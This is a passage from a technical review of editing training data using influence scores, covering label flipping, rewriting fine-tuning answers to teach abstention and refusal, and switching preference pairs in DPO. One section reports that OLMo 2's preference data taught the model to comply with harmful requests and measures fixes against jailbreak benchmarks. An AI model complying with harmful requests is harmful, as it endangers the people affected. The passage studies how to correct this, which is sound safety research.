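The fixed label pushes the model away from class 1 less strongly and divides the benefit more evenly between the other classes. It also has a different end point, because it keeps pulling the model towards 59% for class 2 and 41% for class 3, whereas the loss $-\ln(1-p_1)$ only penalises probability on class 1. The proportionality with removal no longer holds, so the proof does not show that this form of relabelling beats removal, and the case for the multi-class rule depends on experiments.

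### Results on ten datasets

Kong and colleagues tested two-class relabelling with logistic regression on ten public datasets, including medical records, text, advertising clicks and images. The table gives the test loss, averaged over five runs. "Removal" deletes all examples with a harmful influence score, and UIDS samples the training data according to influence.

| Dataset | No intervention | Removal | UIDS | RDIA |
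|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.0914 | 0.0731 | 0.0786 | 0.0649 |
| Diabetes | 0.5170 | 0.5083 | 0.5068 | 0.4920 |
| News20 | 0.5157 | 0.5072 | 0.5075 | 0.5007 |
| Adult | 0.3383 | 0.3383 | 0.3383 | 0.3383 |
| Real-sim | 0.2606 | 0.2605 | 0.2607 | 0.2575 |
| Criteo (1%) | 0.4911 | 0.4995 | 0.4895 | 0.4894 |
| Covtype | 0.6936 | 0.6843 | 0.6784 | 0.6776 |
| Avazu | 0.3449 | 0.3576 | 0.3447 | 0.3447 |
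| MNIST (1 or 7) | 0.0245 | 0.0221 | 0.0238 | 0.0207 |
| CIFAR-10 (cat or dog) | 0.5952 | 0.5946 | 0.5845 | 0.5806 |

RDIA beat removal on nine datasets and tied with it on Adult. It beat UIDS on eight and tied with it on two. It improved on UIDS by 17% on breast cancer and 13% on the digits, but by 3% or less on the other datasets. On Covtype, every method's loss stayed close to 0.693, the loss of a model that always predicts 50%.

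The main text describes relabelling the flagged examples and keeping the rest, but the pseudocode keeps only examples with a negative score, so those that score between zero and $\alpha$ drop out of the training set. The procedure as written therefore combines relabelling with some removal, which makes the comparison with removal less clear.

Kong and colleagues describe all ten datasets as clean, so most of the labels that RDIA flipped were presumably correct. On the digits, it relabelled 71 images and lowered the loss from 0.0245 to 0.0207. Kong and colleagues suggest that relabelling clean but unrepresentative examples makes a model more robust. That may suit a developer who only wants a better classifier, but some of the labels are now false, which is a problem for anyone who also wants to publish the data or use it for another purpose.

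Results for neural networks on the full ten-class image datasets were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, with an eight-layer convolutional network, RDIA lowered the test loss from 0.774 to 0.605, while removal raised it slightly to 0.786. With a smaller network on the same data, RDIA raised the loss from 1.164 to 1.263. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the small network's poor fit, which made its influence scores unreliable. On the digits, RDIA improved on removal only slightly, with losses of 0.0251 against 0.0256 for one network and 0.0281 against 0.0289 for the other.

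The large gain on CIFAR-10 may have other causes. Soft labels tend to make a model less confident, and cross-entropy loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the loss can fall without the model classifying more images correctly. The RDIA experiments report loss but not accuracy. RDIA also continued training from the existing network at a tenth of the original learning rate, which can improve a network by itself. It is unclear from the description of the set-up whether the other methods had the same second phase. However, continuing from the existing network does suit influence functions, since Bae and colleagues found that influence scores describe small movements from the current parameters better than retraining from scratch.

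### Noisy labels and the clean validation set

RDIA gains much more when many labels are wrong. In another experiment on the digits, Kong and colleagues flipped a share of the labels beforehand and varied the threshold. Each cell gives the test loss, with the number of relabelled examples in brackets.

| Labels flipped beforehand | No intervention | $\alpha=0.01$ | $\alpha=0.002$ | $\alpha=0.0002$ |
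|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0245 | 0.0235 (6) | 0.0207 (71) | 0.0903 (530) |
| 20% | 0.2567 | 0.0443 (1,439) | 0.0315 (1,721) | 0.0392 (1,804) |
| 50% | 0.6942 | 0.0903 (3,626) | 0.0519 (4,139) | 0.0410 (4,193) |
| 80% | 1.5975 | 0.1009 (6,140) | 0.0465 (6,545) | 0.0405 (6,589) |

The number of relabelled examples is close to the number of wrong labels. The data contained 11,684 images, and the logistic regression experiments set aside 30% for validation. That leaves about 8,180 images for training, of which about 6,540 would have wrong labels at 80% noise.

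This result depends heavily on the clean validation set. With two classes, flipping 80% of the labels is the same as swapping the class names and then flipping 20%, and only with clean data can one tell that the names are swapped. The validation set, with about 3,500 correctly labelled images, might also be enough to train a good classifier for ones and sevens without the noisy data, but the comparison does not include such a classifier.

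Kong and colleagues tested smaller validation sets on the same task, with 40% of the labels flipped. Without any intervention, the test loss was 0.522. RDIA reduced it to 0.343 with 100 validation images, 0.208 with 200, 0.140 with 500 and 0.085 with 1,000. UIDS reduced it to 0.493 with 100 images and 0.241 with 1,000. RDIA was better at every size, but it overfitted the small validation sets. With 100 images, its loss was 0.068 on the validation set and five times as high on the test set. Flipping labels can change the validation loss a lot, and some of the flips lower that loss without helping on new data.

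### Where relabelling overshoots

The theorem assumes that each relabelling has a small effect and that the effects add up. Its conclusion can fail even when only one example is relabelled. Suppose that ten training examples have identical inputs, nine with label A and one with label B. Logistic regression gives A a probability of 0.9 for this input, but in the clean validation data, 87% of examples with this input are A. The model is slightly too confident in A, so each A example in the training data counts as harmful.

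| Change to one A example | Fitted probability of A | Predicted validation loss | Actual validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| Remove it | 0.889 | 0.388 | 0.388 |
| Relabel it as B | 0.800 | 0.358 | 0.403 |

The influence estimate for removal is accurate to three decimal places. It predicts that relabelling will help ten times as much, but relabelling makes the model overshoot the right answer and end up worse than it started. All nine A examples also have the same positive score, so relabelling every example with positive influence would label all ten examples B, and removing them would leave only the one B example.

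The threshold $\alpha$ protects against such overshooting, but it needs tuning. On the clean digits, lowering it from 0.002 to 0.0002 increased the number of relabelled images from 71 to 530 and the test loss from 0.0207 to 0.0903, nearly four times the loss without intervention. At 80% noise, the lowest of the three thresholds worked best.

### Relabelling with training loss as the selector

Computing influence scores took four to five hours for a small network on the digits and seven to nine hours for the larger network on CIFAR-10. Kong and colleagues therefore developed a second version, RDIA-LS, which selects examples by training loss in less than a second. In each batch, it treats the examples with the highest loss as mislabelled and trains on them with the loss $-\ln(1-p_m)$. It recalculates this loss as the probabilities change, so it avoids the problem with fixed labels.

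RDIA-LS also allows a fairly direct comparison of interventions, because it selects examples by their loss, as a method called self-teaching does. Self-teaching discards the high-loss examples, while RDIA-LS trains the model away from their labels. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly when some training labels were randomly corrupted.

| Dataset | Method | 20% noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
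|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Self-teaching | 94.5 | 92.5 | 86.3 | 76.0 |
| | RDIA-LS | 98.1 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-teaching | 78.9 | 70.9 | 62.8 | 20.3 |
| | RDIA-LS | 82.9 | 77.3 | 67.5 | 25.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-teaching | 47.4 | 40.6 | 30.6 | 13.5 |
| | RDIA-LS | 50.2 | 44.2 | 32.7 | 20.2 |

RDIA-LS had the highest accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 2 to 12 percentage points. Lower confidence cannot explain these gains in accuracy, so they are better evidence for relabelling than the losses reported for the original RDIA. On Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, RDIA-LS scored 69.6%, compared with 64.5% for ordinary training and 69.4% for the best rival method. RDIA-LS only handles wrong labels. It cannot find correctly labelled examples that harm a model, because those need not have a high training loss.

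The version of relabelling with the most convincing results does not use influence. Its results show that a bad example can still be useful after it is selected, but not that attribution should be used to select it.

### Asking a person about conflicting pairs

Another approach again relies on a human reviewer but uses influence to decide what to show them. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) considers data that arrive one example at a time, such as a phone user's reports of what they are doing. In existing methods, the user checks a new label when the model predicts a different one. But the model may predict a different label because it was trained on an earlier wrong one, which these methods never recheck.

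Their method, CINCER, shows the reviewer both. It measures suspicion as the model's probability for its own prediction minus its probability for the label that came with the example. If the difference exceeds 0.2, CINCER searches the earlier data for a counter-example, the training example that does most to make the model doubt the new label. It chooses the example $z_k$ that maximises

$$-\nabla L(\tilde z,\theta)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_k,\theta),$$

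where $\tilde z$ is the new example. This is the influence of $z_k$ on the loss of $\tilde z$, with the Hessian replaced by $F$, the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the curvature and never has a negative value in any direction. In practice, Teso and colleagues compute it only for the network's last layer. They also restrict the search to examples whose label matches the model's prediction, so that the reviewer can see the conflict. For instance, a reviewer might see a new image labelled 4 beside an old image labelled 9. If the old label is right, the new one is probably wrong, and the reverse can also happen.

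To test the method, Teso and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in five datasets. CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more examples than two alternatives. In one alternative, the reviewer checked only the new example. The other also found the counter-example, but if the reviewer confirmed the new label, it deleted the counter-example unchecked. CINCER produced better classifiers than this second alternative on all five datasets, which supports relabelling selected examples rather than removing them.

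CINCER asks the reviewer about two labels each time, while the alternatives ask about one, so the comparison is not quite fair to them. Some of CINCER's advantage must come from the extra human work. Its questions were still well chosen, since only about 5% of them involved no wrong label. CINCER found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with about 50% for the other methods, and corrected roughly two new examples for every counter-example.

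Unlike RDIA, CINCER never changes a label based on a score alone, so a poor influence estimate wastes some of the reviewer's time but does not corrupt the data. The number of questions a person will answer limits the method.

### Choosing the most helpful label

A more ambitious approach uses influence to choose the new label. For each possible class, one can estimate how training on the input with that label would change the validation loss, then select the class that should lower it most. However, the selected label may not be the true one.

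To see why, let $s_k$ be the model's score for class $k$ on this input. The loss with label $k$ is

$$-s_k+\ln\sum_j e^{s_j},$$

and only the first term depends on the label. Up to a constant, the influence of label $k$ on the validation loss $f$ is therefore $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla s_k$. The standard method picks the class for which this is lowest, which means the class whose score it would be most useful to raise on this input. If the model confuses cats with dogs in the validation set, the most useful label for a photograph of a horse might be "dog".

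*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such labels are correct on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, versions of two image datasets with human labelling errors. The standard estimator that Koh and Liang used chose the true label between 5% and 19% of the time with ten classes, where random choice would give 10%, and 0.3% of the time with 100 classes. Some other influence methods did much better, but none exceeded 82% with ten classes or 23% with 100.

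The paper's own method was right between 86% and 95% of the time with ten classes and 71% of the time with 100. It first tunes the trained network on clean validation data, looking for parameters where small movements in any direction leave the loss low (a flat minimum). It then scores each label by

$$-\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta)^\top\tilde H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta),$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the tuned parameters and $\tilde H$ is the curvature of the validation loss. The minus sign appears in the description of the implementation but not in the main definition. It is needed, since without it the method would choose the least plausible class.

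This score is close to zero when the label barely changes the model, as happens when the tuned model already predicts that label. The chosen class will therefore usually be the model's own prediction. That would explain the high accuracy, since the network had been tuned on as many as 10,000 clean images, but it also means that influence adds little to the prediction. Ye and colleagues compare their method with other attribution methods but not with the tuned network's predictions, which would take much less computation.

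Their test also differs from RDIA's, because they check the new labels against the true ones, while Kong and colleagues check whether training on the new labels lowers the test loss. The poor accuracy of standard influence is evidence against using it to repair a dataset, but it does not show that the resulting labels would make a worse classifier, since a false label can sometimes improve the classifier.

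### The fewest labels that flip a prediction

Relabelling can also help examine a model without permanently changing it. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, look for the smallest set of training labels that, if changed, would reverse a particular decision. Someone banned from a website for hate speech could ask for this set, and if its labels were wrong, they would have grounds to contest the ban.

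The algorithm applies to two-class models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. It estimates how much flipping each training label would change the model's probability for the disputed case. It then adds up these estimates, starting with the most effective flips, until the total is enough to reverse the decision. Because this relies on the same additive approximation as RDIA, Yang and colleagues checked the results by retraining with the new labels.

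| Task | Cases where the algorithm found a set | Share of those sets that flipped the prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 99% | 87% |
| Loan defaults | 61% | 80% |
| Movie reviews | 100% | 72–73% |
| Tweets | 100% | 68–75% |
| Essay grades | 76–77% | 51–52% |

The ranges cover two ways of turning text into input features. For many decisions, the sets contained less than 2% of the training data. Between 13% and 49% of the sets failed the retraining test, so a set's size is only an estimate of the minimum. On movie reviews, relabelling the chosen examples changed the predictions more than relabelling the same number of random ones.

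Yang and colleagues also report that fewer examples need to be relabelled than removed to flip a decision. The two-class formula predicts this, because flipping a label always has at least as large an estimated effect as removing the example, and in the same direction. Relabelling can also select examples that the model fits almost perfectly, which would rank near the bottom for removal.

Two experiments tested whether the sets point to real errors. In the first, Yang and colleagues flipped 1,000 of 9,632 labels in the hate speech data. In both of the examples they give, the model then classified a harmless post as hateful, and the algorithm traced the mistake to a single mislabelled post. In the second, they gave loan applicants an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and falsely labelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants who had tag X as defaulters. For misclassified applicants with tag X, an average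 of 60% of the examples in the sets came from the falsified group, compared with 23% for those with tag Y.

The number of training labels that must change to reverse a prediction provides information that the model's confidence and accuracy do not. Changing a few labels would have reversed some very confident hate speech predictions. When Yang and colleagues raised label noise from 0% to 30%, this number fell clearly on average, while test accuracy hardly changed.

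If flipping under 2% of the labels can reverse a decision, a relabelling method that makes mistakes on 2% of the data could also reverse some correct decisions.

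## The case for rewriting answers and switching preferences in language models

A developer relabelling a classifier's training example has to pick another class from a fixed list. In a fine-tuning example for a language model, the target is a written answer, which the developer can replace with any text, including text that teaches the behaviour they want. Preference pairs give less freedom, because the developer can only swap which of the two answers is preferred. Luo and colleagues tested rewriting answers, Xiao and Aranguri tested switching preferences, and both groups compared the results with removing the same examples.

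### An experiment on unanswerable questions

Luo and colleagues studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B) on the same 64,000 prompts and answers.

To measure influence on abstention, they collected 300 questions that a model should decline. Most had no known answer or rested on a false premise. Another language model wrote a short reply to each that declined without mentioning the topic. They defined $f$ as the average log-probability per token that the fine-tuned model gave to these replies. They used EK-FAC to estimate every training example's influence on $f$, then took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking, 2.5% of the data. The model should abstain more often when the helpful end gets more weight and less often when the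 harmful end does.

They then changed the selected examples in one of four ways and trained the model again from the same starting point:

- Deleting them.
- Doubling their weight in the loss.
- Replacing each answer with one of 80 stock replies that decline to answer.
- Replacing each answer with one that encourages the opposite behaviour.

Matched random controls received the same changes. The order of the training data stayed fixed across runs, so reshuffling cannot account for the differences.

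The stock replies ignore the content of the prompt. For example, the comparison of two musical works from the harmful end is replaced by a reply saying that the model is unable to answer. The method takes little effort because nobody has to write a good answer to each prompt, but it only suits behaviours that a stock reply can express. To improve a model's arithmetic this way, someone would have to supply a correct solution for every selected prompt.

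The test set was 1,800 questions from AbstentionBench, a benchmark containing both questions that models should answer and questions that they should not. A language model judged whether each response abstained. The table gives abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | Unchanged data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful end rewritten | Harmful end rewritten |
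|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.632 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.628 | 0.493 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.469 | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.633 |

Rewriting the selected examples beat rewriting random ones in all eight comparisons, although it also made the models somewhat more likely to decline answerable questions. For OLMo2-7B, rewriting the most harmful examples raised recall by 0.164, while rewriting random examples raised it by 0.033, so about four fifths of the gain depended on which examples were rewritten. Rewriting selected examples in the opposite direction reduced abstention by more than making the same change to random ones.

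The weak effects of deleting or doubling the same examples did not depend on the settings. Luo and colleagues tried several other weights for these examples and found no consistent relationship between the size of the change in weight and its effect. They also varied the number of selected examples from 800 to 3,200. Rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect, but deleting or doubling more did not.

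Rewriting adds 1,600 demonstrations of the desired behaviour and deletion adds none, so only the comparison with rewriting randomly chosen examples helps test whether using influence scores to select examples works. For abstention, that comparison suggests that poor selection does not explain the weak results of removal. The scores still did not predict the effects of changing weights.

### Why both ends of the ranking work

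An example's influence on abstention depends on both its prompt and its answer. The influence can be large, whether positive or negative, only if the example's gradient overlaps with the direction in which abstention changes. Prompts that raise the question of whether to answer at all are likely to produce such gradients, and the original answer then strongly affects the sign of the influence. Rewriting replaces that answer but keeps the prompt, so the examples with the most positive and most negative influence can both be good targets.

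To check this, Luo and colleagues trained a probe to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using a model's internal activations. Examples from both ends of the ranking scored well above the rest of the training data. The highest-scoring examples were different ones, and they made poor targets for teaching abstention, probably because many of their answers were already abstentions.

The replacement formula suggests why one end might work better than the other. If $z'$ is the rewritten version of $z$, the predicted change in $f$ is

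$$\frac{\mathcal I_f(z')-\mathcal I_f(z)}{n}.$$

Rewriting a harmful example replaces a negative influence with a positive one, while rewriting a helpful example first removes the positive influence it already had. The table illustrates this with invented influence scores, leaving out the factor $1/n$.

| Example | Influence before rewriting | Influence after rewriting | Predicted effect of changing the weight | Predicted effect of rewriting |
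|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful end | −4 | 6 | 4 (delete) | 10 |
| Helpful end | 4 | 8 | 4 (double) | 4 |
| Random | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

This gives the order seen in three of the four models, with the harmful end first, the helpful end second and random examples last.

Luo and colleagues measured the actual shift by recalculating the scores with the new answers, while keeping the model, its curvature and the gradient of $f$ fixed. Influence rose in every group. The scores of examples from the harmful end changed sign and rose the most, and examples from the helpful end became more helpful.

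That calculation uses a model trained on the original answers, which might bias the result for or against them, so the researchers also compared the answers using Bayesian influence functions, which need no Hessian. This method samples many slightly altered copies of a model and checks whether the loss on a training example rises and falls with the loss on the 300 target replies. The loss on the rewritten answers followed the loss on the target replies more closely than the loss on the originals did, at every stage of training they checked.

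Neither measurement is strong evidence that rewriting works. The stock replies resemble the target replies, so training on them should make the target replies more likely after almost any prompt. Influence estimates of the same kind also predicted effects from deletion and doubling that did not appear after retraining. The recall of the retrained models is better evidence.

Gemma3-4B was the exception, since rewriting the harmful end of its ranking raised recall only 0.019 above the random control. That harmful end shared between 12.5% and 15.2% of its examples with the helpful ends of the other three models, whereas two random sets of 1,600 examples would overlap by about 2.5%. The two OLMo models shared 41.5% of their helpful examples and 49.5% of their harmful ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that these differences may partly explain the result, but they don't claim to have shown it. Because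 of this exception, a developer cannot know in advance which end of the ranking will work better for a new model.

### Refusing harmful requests

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with a different behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They used 300 harmful prompts to compute influence and 100 stock refusals as the new answers. The table gives scores on five tests that use harmful requests or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, with the average in the last column. A higher score means a safer model.

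| Change to the training data | WildJailbreak | Do-Anything-Now | TrustLLM | WildGuard | HarmBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 69.3 | 76.3 | 93.7 | 84.1 | 80.5 |
| Rewrite helpful end | 88.0 | 75.0 | 80.3 | 95.2 | 85.9 | 84.9 |
| Rewrite harmful end | 83.1 | 70.0 | 77.5 | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.8 |
| Rewrite random examples | 79.5 | 67.3 | 75.8 | 91.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| Double helpful end | 77.9 | 66.0 | 75.3 | 92.4 | 81.6 | 78.6 |
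| Double random examples | 79.3 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 79.9 |
| Delete harmful end | 78.4 | 67.7 | 77.3 | 93.2 | 82.5 | 79.8 |
| Delete random examples | 76.3 | 64.3 | 72.8 | 92.1 | 80.6 | 77.2 |

Rewriting the examples at the helpful end of the ranking improved all five scores, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Doubling the weight of the same examples should also have made the model safer, but it lowered all five scores. Rewriting in the opposite direction made the model much less safe.

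The smaller differences may be noise. Doubling or deleting random examples should have had little effect on safety, yet the HarmBench scores for the two random sets differ by 4.7 points. The average gain from rewriting the harmful end is only 1.3 points, well below that difference, but rewriting the helpful end gained 8.8 points on WildJailbreak, which exceeds it.

The helpful end was the better target in the safety experiment, whereas the harmful end had been better for abstention in the same model. Timing may explain the difference. In the abstention experiment, rewriting the helpful end often had a large effect early in training, and rewriting the harmful end caught up later. The safety experiment covers only the early stage.

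### What switching a preference pair does

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the gradient of the DPO loss as $-\beta(1-p)\nabla m$, where $m$ is again the margin between the accepted and rejected answers and $p=\sigma(\beta m)$. Training therefore increases the margin with a strength of $\beta(1-p)$. Deleting the pair removes this effect, while switching the answers changes the gradient to $+\beta p\nabla m$, so training reduces the margin with a strength of $\beta p$.

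| Model's probability for the original order | Push from the original pair | After deletion | After switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $+0.5\beta$ | 0 | $-0.5\beta$ |
| 0.9 | $+0.1\beta$ | 0 | $-0.9\beta$ |

The difference between the original and the switched pair is $\beta\nabla m$ for every value of $p$. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses the length of this vector to score pairs, for models that rate each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. The score is the same whichever answer is currently accepted, so it measures how much a switch would change the training signal but does not indicate whether the pair is wrong.

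Switching can also counteract bad pairs that a ranking misses. Suppose 100 similar pairs teach a model to comply with harmful requests, and a developer finds 60 of them. Deleting the 60 leaves 40 that still teach compliance, whereas switching them gives the model 60 pairs that favour refusal to counter those 40. But switching a good pair by mistake does more harm than deleting it, because the switched pair teaches the wrong preference.

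### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri studied the 378,341 preference pairs for OLMo 2 7B. The research institute AllenAI, which developed the model, had collected answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the highest-scoring one became the accepted answer. The rejected answer was picked at random from the rest.

They found the problem without looking for it. For a sample of user prompts, they recorded how DPO changed the model's response, as a direction in activation space, and compared each change with the directions taught by a sample of preference pairs. They then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. Some groups reflected harmless habits, such as bold headings and longer replies to greetings. In another group, the model had begun to comply with harmful requests, and in the matching pairs the accepted answer complied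 while the rejected one refused.

The model was most likely to comply when the request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Before DPO, it almost never complied. After DPO, it gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time, measured over 100 responses to each of 120 test prompts. A language model judged the responses and agreed with a human reviewer on 90.6% of a sample of 500.

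Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs by comparing each one with an average direction for this behaviour, which they built from 150 other prompts. They then deleted or switched the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO training. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Intervention | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete random pairs | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
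| Delete top-ranked pairs | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Switch random pairs | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Switch top-ranked pairs | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Deleting 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, reduced the harmful response rate by about 63%, and switching that many reduced it by 78%. Switching random pairs reduced the rate by 35%, so part of the effect of switching did not depend on the ranking. Each randomly switched pair roughly cancels an ordinary one, so switching 8% of the data cancels about 16% of what the model would otherwise learn from DPO. The model rarely gave harmful responses before DPO, so weakening DPO should make them less common. It should also reduce the benefits of DPO, and the model's mathematics score did fall.

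The two interventions have much more similar effects when each is compared with its own random control. Choosing pairs by rank instead of at random lowered the rate by 3.8 percentage points for deletion and 3.3 for switching. Switching still produced the lowest rate, but its advantage over deletion may come as much from weakening DPO generally as from correcting bad pairs.

With smaller numbers of pairs, deletion worked better than switching. This is hard to explain, because switching a pair also stops the model from learning compliance from it, and so should have at least as much effect as deleting it. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of corrected pairs to overcome the remaining bad ones. That could explain why switching a few pairs has little effect, but not why it has less effect than deleting them. Variation between training runs may account for part of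 the gap. The rate after deleting random pairs rose from 6.78% to 8.18% and then fell to 6.67%, and the reported error margins, all below half a point, cover only variation between prompts. But at 3,000 pairs deletion also beat switching under two other rankings, by about three points each, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Removing data by source model did better than either. Xiao and Aranguri checked which of the 20 source models had written an unusually large share of the accepted answers in the top-ranked pairs. Under one version of their ranking, deleting every pair that involved the four worst sources reduced harmful responses to 1.17%, with no loss in mathematics performance. Those four models had written nearly a quarter of all accepted answers, so this option suits only developers with plenty of data.

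The case for switching comes from one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model. Xiao and Aranguri explain that OLMo was the only recent, competitive model family whose developers had released the preference data and intermediate models needed for such a test. They found the same behaviour in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and a related one in OLMo 3, where DPO raised harmful responses to certain role-play prompts from 39.3% to 70.0%. This suggests that preference data often contains pairs that produce such behaviour, but they did not test whether switching those pairs helps in these other models.

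Luo and colleagues used four models from three families, so their result on abstention is less likely to be a quirk of one model. However, all four learned from the same 64,000 examples, so the result could still depend on that dataset. Both studies also concern models that decline to answer, either because they cannot know the answer or because they should not help. Declining may be unusually easy to change through fine-tuning data, since refusal was also the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter out.

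### When neither answer is good

Switching preferences makes sense only if the rejected answer is the better one. In the top-ranked OLMo 2 pairs, the rejected answer was usually a refusal, so switching taught the model to refuse. If both answers had complied with a harmful request, deleting the pair would have been safer.

Some refusals are not clearly better either. In one pair that Xiao and Aranguri give as an example of contaminated data, a user asks for a mock-medieval insult for someone called Tobi. The accepted answer calls him "dumber than a turnip" and the rejected answer refuses to help. Many people would find the insult harmless, and switching the preference would teach the model to refuse a request for a joke.

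Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, give such cases a category of their own. Their method doesn't use attribution. It judges each pair during training by the model's current margin and divides its weight between three possibilities, each with its own loss:

- If the pair is clean, the loss is the usual $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$.
- If the answers are the wrong way round, it is the switched loss $-\log\sigma(-\beta m)$.
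- If the pair is a tie, it is $\log(1+e^{|\beta m|})$, which is smallest when $m=0$ and so discourages a strong preference for either answer.

A tie can mean that the answers are equally good or equally bad, or that the model has too little evidence to choose.

In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the option to switch contributed more than the tie option. The full method won 59.0% of comparisons against a model trained with ordinary DPO, averaged over four test sets. It won 57.6% without the tie option and 51.6% without the option to switch. A version that only gave uncertain pairs less weight won 53.4%. These results favour switching over reweighting. The tie option matters more when the data contains many ties. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally rated answers, their method won 68.5% of comparisons, while a method that can reverse pairs but has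 no tie option won 51.6%.

The tie loss only stops the model from learning an arbitrary preference. It cannot supply a good answer when the pair has none. The margin compares the two answers without measuring the quality of either, so a model with a strong preference between two bad answers would not treat the pair as a tie.

More recent work suggests that switching may be unnecessary. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives suspect pairs less weight but never reverses them, and reports that this matches PLC-DPO at every rate of wrong labels tested. Its simulations also show that assuming some pairs are the wrong way round can do harm when all the labels are clean. Two methods that make this assumption had errors of 0.311 and 0.445 in estimating the true preferences, compared with 0.162 for ordinary DPO and 0.178 for the reweighting method.

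### Using influence to help people revise their feedback

A developer can ask people to check preference pairs instead of switching them automatically. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied this idea to reward models, which learn from these pairs to score answers and then guide a chatbot's training. To find pairs in which the human rater had chosen an answer because it was long, they computed each pair's influence on the reward model's loss on a validation set where the better answer was also the shorter one.

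They then had people check the 100 pairs ranked most harmful in a widely used dataset of human preferences, along with 100 random pairs.

| Pairs | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Checking the pairs flagged by influence found more than three times as many wrong labels as checking pairs at random, which would save reviewers a lot of time. But switching all 100 flagged pairs would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct labels wrong. In the other 15 pairs, neither order is right. At this level of accuracy, the ranking is much more useful for deciding which pairs people should check than for deciding which to switch.

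Min and colleagues also added some wrong labels to the data on purpose, then automatically switched the most harmful pairs. The retrained reward model became more accurate on the validation set, but this is weak evidence for switching because they had used the same set to choose the pairs. The shorter answer is also always right in that set, so a reward model could do well by learning to prefer short answers regardless of quality.

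A further experiment used influence to change how a rater judges answers, which would improve future labels as well as existing ones. It simulated two raters, Alice, an expert, and Bob, a non-expert. Both score an answer by a weighted sum of its ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but their weights differ. For instance, Alice counts verbosity against an answer, while Bob counts it in favour. Bob labelled 8,218 pairs and agreed with Alice on about 73% of them. Alice labelled only 432 pairs, which served as the validation set.

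Min and colleagues trained a reward model on Bob's labels and computed each label's influence on the loss for Alice's pairs. They divided Bob's pairs into helpful and harmful ones, fitted a simple classifier to separate the two groups by their ratings, and used the result to update Bob's weights. The accuracy of Bob's labels, judged against Alice's, rose by 15.8%, and the method worked with about 50 expert pairs. The reward model trained on his new labels improved by only 2.2%.

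The raters in this experiment were simulated. The simulation assumes that Alice and Bob always agree on how correct an answer is and differ only in how much weight they give to correctness, but real non-experts may not notice that an answer is wrong. Bob also follows the classifier exactly when he adjusts his weights, using the scores for all his pairs. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a real person would be more likely to look at a few of the most influential pairs and try to work out what they had been getting wrong.

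## The case for editing inputs and generating new examples

Relabelling and response rewriting change an example's target but not its input. A developer can also keep the label and edit the input, for instance by altering some pixels in a photograph, or leave the example unchanged and generate new ones. Both options suit data whose labels are already correct, and generation also suits data with gaps, such as the missing records of children in Koh and Liang's hospital data.

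### From the weight of an example to its content

Suppose a developer replaces the input $x$ of an example $z=(x,y)$ with $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small edit. The replacement formula needs the difference between the new gradient and the old one. For a small edit, this difference is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta L(x+\delta,y)-\nabla_\theta L(x,y)\approx\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta.$$

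The matrix in brackets is the mixed derivative of the loss. It has a row for every parameter and a column for every number in the input, and each entry gives the rate at which one parameter's gradient changes as one pixel changes. Putting it into the replacement formula gives the predicted change in any quantity $f$:

$$\Delta f\approx g^\top\delta,\qquad g=-\frac1n\big[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)\big]^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta).$$

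The vector $g$ has one entry per pixel. Brightening a pixel with a positive entry should raise $f$, and darkening it should lower $f$.

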